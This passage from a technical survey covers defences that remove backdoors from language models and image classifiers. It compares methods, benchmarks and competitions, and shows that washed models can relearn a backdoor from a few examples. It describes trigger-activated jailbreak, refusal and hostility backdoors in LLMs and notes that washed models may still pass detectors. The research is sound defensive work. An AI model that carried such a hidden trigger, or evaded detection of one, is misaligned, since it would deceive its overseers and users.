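The defender does not need to know the trigger but still has to guess the behaviour. Li and Kim took the channels they had found for one hostility backdoor and reset them in models with other backdoors. This reduced the attack success rate to 5% or less for four other hostility backdoors, but only from 99% to 84% for a refusal backdoor. Resetting channels found by planting refusal backdoors brought the latter below 8%. A defender with no idea what the attacker wanted would have to plant backdoors for many behaviours, fine-tuning two models for each.

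### Overwriting the attacker's response

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which the defender's backdoor takes over the attacker's. They began with a Qwen2.5-7B model that started its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". As the defender, they planted two more triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trained the model to answer both with "What can I say". The attacker's trigger then tended to produce "What can I say" as well.

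In the middle of the network, the three triggers produced scattered patterns of activations at the last token of each prompt. At the final layer, the activations for prompts with any of the three triggers formed one cluster, away from those for clean prompts.

This clustering is weak evidence that the backdoors share a mechanism. The final layer's activations at the last token determine the next word, so prompts that get the same response should be close together there. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the new response overwriting the old one. Better evidence comes from a test on a model with a jailbreak backdoor, in which they made single attention heads attend evenly to all earlier tokens. Before they planted their own triggers, disturbing a head in layer 5 or 11 this way reduced the attacker's ASR by 97% on average. Afterwards, the reductions in those layers were about 20%,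 while those in layers 4, 6 and 7 had risen from under 30% to between 85% and 96%. Planting new backdoors had apparently changed which layers the old one depended on.

Their method, Locphylax, has two stages. In the first, the defender plants two triggers and adds a penalty that pulls their activations together, because overwriting alone did not catch every prompt with the attacker's trigger. If h is the final-layer activation for a prompt and μ₁ and μ₂ are the average activations for the two triggers, the penalty is the average of

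‖h − μ₁‖² + ‖h − μ₂‖²

over prompts with the first trigger, plus the same average for the second. The defender scales it by a power of ten so that it starts at about the same size as the ordinary training loss. In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the model to give normal answers to clean prompts and to prompts with the planted triggers. If the attacker's trigger now leads to the same response as the planted ones, correcting that response should correct all three.

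The main test used a sentiment task and three attackers' triggers: a word, a phrase and a long passage. The table gives average ASR over the three.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

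Clean accuracy stayed at or slightly above its starting level. The paper's headline average ASR of 4.41% "across multiple benchmarks" matches the mean of the three figures in the last row, so it seems to cover a single task, in which the backdoor only adds "Aha" to an otherwise correct answer.

Lin and colleagues also tested more serious behaviours. Against backdoors planted through poisoned human feedback or direct editing of the weights, Locphylax left an ASR of at most 8.3%. Against a backdoor that made the model begin with a refusal and then give a harmful answer, it left 0%, although with only 26 test prompts the true rate could be as high as about 11%. It did worst when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, leaving an ASR of 23.1%. The two triggers that Locphylax plants are both short strings, so they may be less able to overwrite a trigger of another form.

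A defender can also keep the planted backdoor and use it every time the model runs. *P2P* (2025) adds benign triggers to a small part of the training data and pairs them with alternative labels. A sentiment classifier might learn to answer "A" or "B" instead of "positive" or "negative" when the benign trigger is present. The defender then includes that trigger in every prompt, which restricts the model to the alternative labels and keeps the attacker's backdoor from activating. The paper reports that this greatly reduces ASR and preserves performance.

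This protects the model in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker's backdoor is removed from the weights. Anyone who runs the model without the benign trigger may still be exposed, as with activation steering. Alternative labels are also easier to define for a classifier than for free text. PDB, an earlier method that keeps a defensive backdoor, left average ASRs of 18% to 40% in Lin and colleagues' sentiment tests.

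### Training one backdoor away

The simplest version plants a backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, without scoring channels or clustering activations. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first checked whether different jailbreak backdoors affect a model in similar ways. They measured the average change in activations from adding each trigger to a prompt, then compared these changes across triggers. From the middle layers on, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two strings or two writing styles, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Some of this similarity may again come from similar outputs, since all the triggers made the model give harmful answers.

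The defender trains the suspect model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain the word "BadMagic", then trains it to refuse 200 such requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the unknown backdoor's attack success rate from 83.8% to 1.0% when the trigger was a random string, from 92.9% to 7.1% when it was Shakespearean style, and from 77.8% to 2.0% when it was a sentence structure. Training on refusals without first planting a backdoor reduced the rates only to 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%. BEEAR reduced them to 8.1%, 58.6% and 16.2%, but it ruined the model's general helpfulness in the random-string case. Planting and removing a backdoor slightly increased helpfulness in Llama and reduced it by about half a point out of ten in Mistral-7B.

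The random-string backdoor may have been easy to trigger with another string. Before the defender had planted anything, "BadMagic" made that model answer 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% without a trigger. This can't explain the results for the style and sentence-structure backdoors, where "BadMagic" initially had little effect.

As with Li and Kim's method, success depended on knowing what behaviour the attacker had planted. A planted backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove a jailbreak backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues therefore assume that the defender knows what the attacker wanted, and suggest planting several kinds of backdoor if the defender doesn't.

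*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, gives the most direct evidence on transfer between behaviours. They used six models: two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, in four pairs:

- continuing the text in French or in German
- describing something positive or something negative
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
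- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". To remove one backdoor, they inserted its trigger into 1% of a set of ordinary texts, left the rest of each text unchanged and trained the model on the set for 20 steps. They then measured the ASR of all eight backdoors. They also trained a control model in the same way, but without any triggers.

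In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. When removing one backdoor suppressed another, removing the second usually suppressed the first. The control training did not weaken any backdoor, so ordinary forgetting can't explain this suppression.

The two fixed-sentence backdoors were exceptions. Both kept an ASR near 100% when any of the other six was removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did affect some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as switching language. The model can't simply have learned to ignore strings of three strange words, because all eight triggers had that form and the fixed sentences would have disappeared too.

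To explain why some removals transfer, they introduce the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD). Take texts that contain the French trigger. For each attention head and MLP, measure how far its activation moves when training removes the French backdoor itself. This gives one number for each component, and the list of numbers is the reference. Then measure the same distances after removing a different backdoor. If d_ℓ(b′) is the average distance that removing backdoor b′ moves component ℓ, and b is the backdoor of interest, then

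CASD(b′, b) = Σ_ℓ |d_ℓ(b′) − d_ℓ(b)|.

For example, suppose that removing the French backdoor moves three components by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3. If removing the German one moves them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the CASD is 0.2. If removing "BOB" moves them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the CASD is 0.7. Removing the German backdoor is closer to successfully removing the French one, so it should weaken the French backdoor more than removing "BOB" does.

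ASR usually fell as CASD fell. Bouger and colleagues compared CASD with the remaining ASR at each step of training, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together. The correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. As CASD fell, ASR stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, at a threshold that varied between backdoors and models.

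The correlation does not show that a similar shift causes the removal. A model that has stopped switching to French must have different activations on texts with the French trigger, whatever stopped it. Any method of suppressing the backdoor could therefore bring those activations closer to the reference and reduce CASD. CASD also measures only how far each component moved, so two removals could push a component equally far in opposite directions and still have a CASD of zero. Calculating it requires texts with the attacker's trigger, so a defender can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

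In Llama and Qwen, all eight backdoors came from the same 50 training steps, which may have encouraged them to share weights. The Gaperon models are a harder test because their French and German backdoors date from pretraining, while Bouger and colleagues planted the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter model, removing the later lower-case backdoor weakened both of the pretraining backdoors. This is encouraging because Fine-mixing and OrthoPurify can't remove backdoors from pretraining.

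One proposal is for developers to plant backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, as a kind of vaccination, or for defenders to do both with a finished model. Removing a backdoor never lowered a score on the three standard tests by as much as a point relative to the control, and in a few cases scores rose by one or two points. For some models, the training that planted the backdoors lowered scores more than removal did. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score fell from 74.7 to 70.0 during that training, and removal did not restore it. Llama-3.1-8B lost only about one point.

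### When only the planted backdoor goes

All eight triggers had the same form, so the transfer might depend partly on that form. Bouger and colleagues ran one small test of this, replacing the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Bouger and colleagues attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors, since transfer between these two behaviours had not been strong before. The test therefore does not show how much the trigger's form matters. Iwahana and colleagues' results suggest that it matters less when both backdoors have the same behaviour.

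A clearer failure comes from *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, September 2026), which studied search agents. In these agents, a language model repeatedly sends queries to a retriever, a separate network that ranks documents by relevance. Xu, Hua and Xiao put the backdoor in the retriever. When a question contained the word "author", one version ranked irrelevant passages above useful ones, and another kept returning the same article about Pavia Cathedral. In both cases the agent gave worse answers.

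They then tried to wash the retriever with BPO (backdoor purification via overwriting), a method designed for image classifiers. The defender spends five epochs planting their own trigger, then trains the retriever to return the correct documents when that trigger is present, with a penalty that favours small weights. The planted trigger leads each query to another query's document in the all-to-all version, and leads every query to the same document in the all-to-one version.

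The table gives the agent's F1 score, which measures how many words its answers share with the correct ones, on two sets of questions. Successful washing would raise the score with the trigger to roughly the score without it. The two starting rows differ because they come from different backdoored retrievers. The scores for each defence come from the point in training where the agent did best on triggered questions.

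| Retriever | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, before fine-tuning or pruning | 54.0 | 25.6 | – | – |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 70.6 | 47.5 |
| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 71.7 | 47.6 |
| Backdoored, before BPO | 57.0 | 28.1 | 71.2 | 48.7 |
| After BPO, all-to-all | 53.6 | 27.5 | 70.6 | 47.7 |
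| After BPO, all-to-one | 56.0 | 26.0 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

BPO did not remove the attacker's backdoor from the retriever at any point in training, and scores with the attacker's trigger were always slightly lower than before. It did remove the defender's own backdoor. In a check of the all-to-one version on 512 training examples, the defender's trigger made the retriever return its chosen document 100% of the time after the first stage and 0% after the second.

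This resembles the second case in the toy model, where training removes the link from the defender's trigger and leaves the shared part largely intact. Alternatively, the two backdoors may have shared nothing. Similar behaviour was evidently not enough for removing one to remove the other. The scores before BPO are identical to those of the retriever that always returned the cathedral article, so the attacker's backdoor and the all-to-one version both led every triggered query to one fixed document. Perhaps backdoors that return a fixed document are like Bouger and colleagues' backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, which remained after other backdoors were removed.

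The result is stronger evidence against BPO than against the whole family of methods. Xu and colleagues adapted BPO from image classification using their own training settings, and they leave open whether a better adaptation would work. They also tested it on a retriever, while the other studies used chat models. BPO has no equivalent of Locphylax's clustering penalty or Li and Kim's search for shared channels.

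Even so, the loss of a defender's own backdoor isn't evidence that the attacker's is gone. A better check would be to plant two backdoors with different triggers and behaviours, remove only one, and see whether the other still works. If it does, the removal didn't transfer even between the defender's own backdoors, and there is little reason to expect it to remove the attacker's. If the second backdoor also stops working, the result is more encouraging, but a defender who chose French and German could still miss a backdoor that uses a fixed sentence.

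## How washing is measured

Researchers usually test a washing method on a backdoor they planted themselves. They train a model on poisoned data, check that the trigger works, wash the model without using the trigger, and then compare attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy with their starting values. Because they know the trigger and the attacker's output, they can measure ASR directly, which a real defender can't. The result may not hold for other backdoors.

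### One rating for two aims

Washing is useless if it removes the backdoor but ruins the model, so benchmarks often combine the two measurements. BackdoorBench, a shared benchmark for image classifiers, uses the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Xu and colleagues credit in *TARE* to the paper on FT-SAM:

DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in accuracy) + 1] / 2.

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. Suppose washing reduces ASR from 95% to 2% while clean accuracy rises from 91.5% to 93.3%. The fall in ASR is 0.93. The fall in accuracy is −0.018, which the formula replaces with zero, so the rating is

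(0.93 − 0 + 1) / 2 = 0.965.

The rating would also be 0.965 if accuracy had stayed at 91.5%. Without the clipping at zero, it would be 0.974. Clipping prevents an unrelated improvement from raising a defence's rating, but it also hides the rise in accuracy. A rise deserves attention because removing a backdoor shouldn't make a model better at its ordinary task.

The formula also weights a percentage point of ASR the same as a percentage point of accuracy. If ASR starts at 95%, a defence that lowers it to 12% without reducing accuracy scores 0.915, and so does one that lowers it to 2% but reduces accuracy by ten points. A ten-class classifier whose accuracy falls from 91.5% to random guessing, and whose ASR falls to 10%, scores 0.52, slightly more than it would with no defence.

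BackdoorBench provides common code for attacks and defences, so different defences can wash the same models. It started with 8 attacks and 9 defences, and now has 16 attacks and evaluations of 11,492 combinations of attack, defence and settings. The leaderboard covers four image datasets, several kinds of network and a range of poisoning rates.

A defence's success against one attack is a poor predictor of its success against another. Xu and colleagues used BackdoorBench's code to test plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) at a 10% poisoning rate. These defences brought the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% or less in all 33 runs against the simple patch attack, but in only 1 of 69 runs against a blended trigger and three other attacks. Defences also differ widely in how much they reduce the model's accuracy. In BackdoorBench's own results, the average loss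 ranged from 0.05 percentage points for one defence to 24.4 for another, and the largest single loss was 47.5 points.

### Washing a model that was never poisoned

The standard test attributes the whole loss of accuracy to removing the backdoor, but fine-tuning or pruning would change the accuracy of any model. To measure that change, Xu and colleagues trained a twin for each backdoored model, with the same architecture, training schedule and random seed. The twins were meant to have no poisoned images, but BackdoorBench's code does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most had ten among 50,000. They accepted a twin only if its attack success rate was below 5%.

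They then ran the same defence on both models. If Q is clean accuracy and D is the defence, the two costs are

reported cost = Q(poisoned) − Q(D(poisoned)),
tare = Q(twin) − Q(D(twin)).

The tare is named after the weight of an empty container, which a scale subtracts to find the weight of the contents. The table gives averages over up to 11 training runs for the patch attack on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

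| Defence | Reported cost | Tare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 1.77 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | −1.27 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | 6.50 | 2.49 | 4.01 |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 1.39 | 2.70 | −1.31 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | −1.85 |

All seven defences made the twins less accurate, by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. Fine-pruning did not appear to reduce the poisoned models' accuracy, but it lowered the twins' accuracy by about a point. An eighth defence, ABL, which works on the poisoned training set, lowered the twins' accuracy by 33 points on average.

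The last column reflects both the effect of removing the backdoor and the poisoned models' lower starting accuracy. Those models started about two points below their twins, so a defence that retrains the model could recover more accuracy on them. Xu and colleagues could not determine how much each factor contributes, so they report the tare beside the usual accuracy loss instead of subtracting it.

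The tare matters most to a defender who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected cost is

p × reported cost + (1 − p) × tare.

If 10% of models have a backdoor (p = 0.1), I-BAU lowers a model's score by an average of 0.1 × 3.85 + 0.9 × 5.70 ≈ 5.5 points, and plain fine-tuning lowers it by about 0.2. Benchmarks normally cover only p = 1, where every model has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse is meant to avoid needless repairs by repairing a model only when its detector finds a backdoor, but the detector wrongly flagged 5 of the 11 clean twins, which lost 2.7 points each on average when repaired.

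The figure for ANP is too favourable, because BackdoorBench chooses ANP's pruning threshold using ASR on the test set, which a defender doesn't have. With a rule that ignored ASR, the tare rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

#### The setting that made accuracy rise

Washing seems to improve some models because BackdoorBench undertrains them. BackdoorBench trains most of its models for 100 epochs with a learning rate that falls smoothly towards zero. For WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP (an attack that uses reduced colour depth as its trigger), it keeps the schedule from the attacks' original code, which trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs and lowers the learning rate at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. BackdoorBench trains these models for only 100 epochs, so their learning rate never falls.

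To test this explanation, Xu and colleagues swapped the schedules of WaNet and the patch attack and changed nothing else. The table gives the average tare for plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD. A negative tare means washing made the twin more accurate.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy before washing | Average tare |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (BackdoorBench's setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
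| WaNet | Falls smoothly | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| Patch | Falls smoothly (BackdoorBench's setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| Patch | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 |

Changing this one setting reversed the sign for both attacks, and 131 of the 132 results followed the schedule. The twins had no working backdoor, so the gain of 1.84 points can't have come from removing one. On BackdoorBench's leaderboard, fine-tuning and NAD brought models whose accuracies spanned 31 points to within 3.5 points of one another, so the reported loss of accuracy depends heavily on each model's starting accuracy.

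The reversal also appeared with the BPP attack, with the FT-SAM defence, on CIFAR-100, in another type of network and in a second toolkit. It held at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 1%, most of the attacks failed to implant a working backdoor, so those runs could not test whether the reversal holds at that rate.

The clipping in DER is a problem for undertrained models. It counted an accuracy gain as zero in 13 of 15 leaderboard results for the three undertrained attacks, but in none of 25 results for five attacks with properly trained models. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and found two, on methods called TSBD and CGD, that rely on these results to claim that washing does not reduce accuracy. The CGD paper reports a gain of 3.4 points for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule and ran CGD on a twin, accuracy fell by 0.4 points. TSBD lowered its twin's accuracy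 by 2.6 points.

The error rarely changes which defence comes out ahead on a given attack, because every defence starts from the same model. With the schedule corrected, only 3 of 28 pairs of defences changed order in the WaNet ranking, and the differences within those pairs were too small to be reliable. The error matters more for comparisons between attacks and for any claim that washing does no harm to the model. Researchers who can't train a twin can instead run the defence on two or three ordinary clean models made with the same recipe. For fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and Shared Adversarial Unlearning, using one such model in place of the twin gave an average error of 0.12 to 0.68 points. These conclusions are based on small image classifiers. Xu and colleagues also ran an exploratory check on two language models but base no claim on it.

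### Scoring free-form text

A language model can refuse a request or insult the user in many ways, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) depends on the rule testers use to decide whether an attack succeeded.

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a shared benchmark for language models that generate text. It covers 8 attacks, 7 scenarios and 6 model architectures in over 200 experiments, and includes 7 defences. Some attacks poison the training data or edit the weights. Others manipulate the model's internal activations or hijack its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

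According to Kim and colleagues, BackdoorLLM counts an answer as a successful attack if it contains any keyword from a list. For backdoors that cause refusals, the list includes "sorry", "I do not", "will not" and "is unsure". This rule counts "The battery will not charge below freezing" as a refusal but misses the refusal "That is beyond what I can discuss". *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) instead describes the benchmark as requiring the answer to contain the whole target sentence word for word. Papers that cite BackdoorLLM can therefore report ASRs that aren't comparable.

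Exact matching, the stricter rule, can miss a backdoor completely. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tests whether distillation passes backdoors from teacher models to students. Exact matching gave every student an ASR of 0.0%, but when a language model judged the answers, some students were found to refuse up to 85.5% of prompts with the trigger. They had learned to refuse without using the exact sentence. The judge seems reliable, since it agreed with a human on 49 of 50 answers. For the teachers, which do use the exact sentence, the two methods gave rates within one percentage point of each other. A defender who used distillation as a wash and checked only for the exact sentence would have wrongly concluded that these students were clean.

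*why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar check to two methods from *Backdoor Attribution*. The planted backdoor made the model answer "I am sorry. I can not help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024". Disabling 32 attention heads in Llama-2-7B reduced ASR to 65%, as measured by exact matching. But 58 of the 256 answers were variations on "We are sorry", and ASR was about 99% when the judge counted every kind of refusal.

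The post's author also measured how often the model gave good answers again:

behavioural ASR = 1 − (share of good answers after washing) / (share expected without the backdoor).

In Llama-2, subtracting the "backdoor vector" from the activations raised the share of good answers to triggered prompts to 30.5%, compared with an expected 65.6%. The behavioural attack success rate (ASR) was therefore 1 − 0.305/0.656 ≈ 54%, a reduction of 46%. Measured by exact matching, the reduction was 95%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction was 28% by the behavioural measure and 75% by exact matching.

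Exact matching also gave misleading results about where to intervene. In Llama-2, layer 20 scored best by exact matching, but 69.5% of the answers from intervening there were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Intervening at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

The behavioural measure also has a weakness, because it counts any bad answer against the wash, whether the backdoor still works or washing damaged the model. Testing the same model without the trigger helps to tell these apart. In this case, disabling heads had caused damage too, since both models began to refuse some ordinary requests.

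*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (November 2026) uses a judge to measure both ASR and clean utility. Masked diffusion models generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing strictly from left to right. A partial or paraphrased version of the attacker's output counts as a successful attack, but an empty answer doesn't. If washing left a model unable to write anything, its ASR would therefore be zero, and only the clean utility test would reveal the problem. For that test, the judge compares the poisoned and repaired models' answers to the same clean prompt, in random order, and scores each from 1 to 5. This can detect damage from washing, but like the standard test for image classifiers, it uses the poisoned model as the baseline.

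### The Anti-BAD Challenge

In most studies, the people who propose a washing method also choose the attacks and settings for testing it. In the Anti-BAD Challenge, a competition held with the IEEE SaTML conference, the organisers made these choices. The competition had two tasks in each of three tracks: generating English text, classifying English text, and classifying text in more than 35 languages. According to its *Call for Participation* (2025), the organisers poisoned each model by a different, undisclosed method. For each task, the *Starter Kit* contained three backdoored models with the same architecture.

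Teams in the Anti-BAD Challenge had no access to the training data, a clean reference model or information about the backdoors. From November 2025 to January 2026, they could develop their methods on practice models and check them against triggered examples. In the February test phase, they received new models and unlabelled inputs. The *Competition Rules* required each solution to finish within 24 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. Teams were scored on their models' outputs, so the results measure everything a team did to produce them, including any combination of the three models.

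The Anti-BAD Challenge organisers published two scoring formulas. The challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios* page, written before the test, gives the score as clean utility minus ASR. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) leaderboard gives it as the geometric mean of utility and backdoor mitigation. If mitigation is 1 − ASR, a model with 90% utility and 20% ASR scores 70% by the first formula and √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 85% by the second. The organisers almost certainly used the geometric mean, because the leaderboard's description accompanies the final scores. The overall score is the plain average of the six task scores, although the earlier page described a ranking based on combined ranks.

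| Entry | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Classification 1 | Classification 2 | Multilingual 1 | Multilingual 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST_ICT (winner) | 90.86 | 92.43 | 95.49 | 95.83 | 95.08 | 76.21 | 90.98 |
| Clean reference | 87.29 | 89.44 | 88.15 | 91.86 | 96.82 | 71.14 | 87.45 |
| Weight averaging | 91.20 | 92.87 | 75.73 | 75.20 | 89.47 | 62.44 | 81.15 |

The clean reference is a set of models trained without any poison, so they never had a backdoor. The winning team's models scored higher than the reference, perhaps because they made fewer ordinary mistakes, which also lower the score. The higher score therefore does not show that they were freer of backdoors.

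Simple weight averaging, the organisers' baseline, beat the winner on both generation tasks. The winner's lead came mainly from English classification, where it was about 20 points ahead. Six of the nine teams beat the baseline overall, and only the winner beat the clean reference.

Averaging looked better in the practice phase. On the two English classification tasks, it scored 0.5 and 7.4 points below the clean reference with the practice models, but 12.4 and 16.7 points below with the new ones. Averaging three models with different backdoors was evidently not always enough to dilute the backdoors.

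### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

The US government's TrojAI programme tested teams on a mix of clean and backdoored models without telling them which were which. As Reese and colleagues describe, the standards institute NIST trained the models and withheld test data with and without triggers. Each team's program received the models, sometimes with a few examples, and returned washed versions, which NIST ran on the withheld data. Teams could also add a step that screened or altered inputs while the model ran.

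The main score was fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after)/(ASR before) × (accuracy after)/(accuracy before).

For clean models, the first factor is 1, so only accuracy counts. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, replaces accuracy. Multiplying the factors prevents a large fall in ASR from making up for a ruined model. The classifier reduced to random guessing, which had a DER of 0.52, has a fidelity of only (0.85/0.95) × (10/91.5) ≈ 0.10.

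#### Image classifiers

For the image round in June 2024, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024) provided 288 models for developing and testing methods. The table compares simple weight pruning with two versions of PSMA, a method from the research institute SRI.

| Method | ASR after | Accuracy, backdoored models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
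| PSMA, rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the final report gives the last fidelity as 0.94. Either figure is high, but PSMA leaves the backdoor in the weights, so it is not washing in the strict sense. It is a second network that monitors the classifier's activations and rejects or corrects them. SRI trained it on 288 known street-sign classifiers, half of them with patch backdoors, using up to 20 poisoned examples from each, a collection few defenders have. PSMA also depends on 300 reference images. In a separate test, taking these from a different domain raised the remaining ASR from 18% to 29%.

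Pruning did more damage to clean models than to backdoored ones. A test without clean models would have missed this.

#### Language models

The language-model round was much harder. According to NIST's *mitigation-llm-instruct-oct2024*, the test set had 21 models, each a version of Llama-3.1-8B or the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. NIST aimed for attack success rates of 50%, 80% and 95% before washing, and put the triggers at random places in the prompts. Teams had two example models to practise on and one hour of computing time for each test model.

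The best entry on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52 and left an average ASR of 66%. That fidelity is not far above the 9/21 ≈ 0.43 that a team would have scored by returning every model unchanged. An unchanged model scores 1 if it is clean and 0 if it has a backdoor, and the leaderboard's MMLU averages imply that 9 of the 21 models were clean.

The entry that reduced ASR the most, to 41%, also reduced the average MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from random guessing on four-choice questions. Its fidelity was 0.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

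#### The programme's conclusions

Reese and colleagues think two methods for correcting the weights are promising. SEAM trains the suspect model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it with the correct labels. ETF-FT replaces the final layer with a fixed, highly symmetrical set of random weights and fine-tunes everything before it. ETF-FT resembles the experiment in which Min and colleagues froze a random final layer.

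They still conclude that complete removal is unsolved. The methods they tested can reduce the threat, but none can guarantee that a model is clean. Methods also transferred poorly between domains, so one that worked on images often needed substantial changes before it worked on text. Many of the detection programs were overfitted to a particular round and sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the models.

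A wash that only partly works could also make a backdoor harder to detect. Four detectors perfectly separated clean language models from ones with an ASR above 95%. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their performance varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as random guessing. Those backdoors were weak from the start, so the test doesn't show what happens after washing. Still, a washed model that passes a detector may contain a backdoor.

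Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations check where models and data come from, filter inputs, monitor models in use, and have a dedicated team test models before deployment. The programme did not cover the largest language models, advanced reasoning models or AI agents.

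## Whether removal lasts and holds against unforeseen attacks

A low attack success rate (ASR) after washing shows that the original trigger no longer works on the model as it is now. The model may still contain a residual backdoor, meaning whatever remains of the planted behaviour after the model stops showing it. Sleeper agents that researchers trained to talk like pirates still had one, and the backdoor returned when the models learned to speak normally again.

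### Relearning from a handful of images

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested washed models by trying to teach them the backdoor again. They fine-tuned each washed CIFAR-10 classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten contained the trigger. They had to keep the number of trigger images very small, because ten images with a patch trigger would have raised the attack success rate considerably even in a classifier that had never had a backdoor.

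The table gives ASR after washing and after this retraining. SSBA uses a nearly invisible trigger that differs from image to image, and the clean-label attack keeps the correct labels on its poisoned images. BTI-DBF is a wash that searches for the trigger and trains the model to ignore what it finds.

| Model | Patch (5 images) | Blended (1 image) | SSBA (10 images) | Clean-label (2 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
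| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 1.6% → 100% | 5.8% → 100% | 1.6% → 94.0% | 2.5% → 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 2.1% → 100% | 2.0% → 78.9% | 4.8% → 72.2% | 3.1% → 97.9% |
| Feature Shift Tuning (FST) | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
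| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

The five established washes all looked successful at first but lost most of their effect after a few minutes of training. Exact purification kept its effect, but it is useful as a benchmark and impractical as a defence, because the defender needs the real trigger to train on triggered images with correct labels. Some backdoors came back only partly in other architectures. The patch attack's success rate returned to 17.9% in a ResNet-50 washed with I-BAU, compared with 85.1% in one washed with FST.

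A version of the toy model suggests why relearning can be so fast. In this version, the trigger adds v·p to the target class's score, where p is how strongly the earlier layers respond to the trigger and v is the weight the last layer gives that response. Suppose washing reduces v to almost zero, which brings ASR to zero, but leaves p at 5. If later training includes a triggered example, the gradient for v is proportional to p, so one step raises the score in proportion to p², which is 25. In a model that never had a backdoor, p might be 0.1 and p² only 0.01, so the same step would raise the score 1/2,500 as much.

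This matters most for models that somebody will train again. If a company washes a downloaded model and then fine-tunes it on web data, a few poisoned examples that would have been harmless to a clean model could restore the backdoor.

### The path back to the backdoored weights

To find out what exact purification does differently, Min and colleagues mixed each washed model with the backdoored one it came from:

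W_t = (1 − t)W₀ + tW₁,

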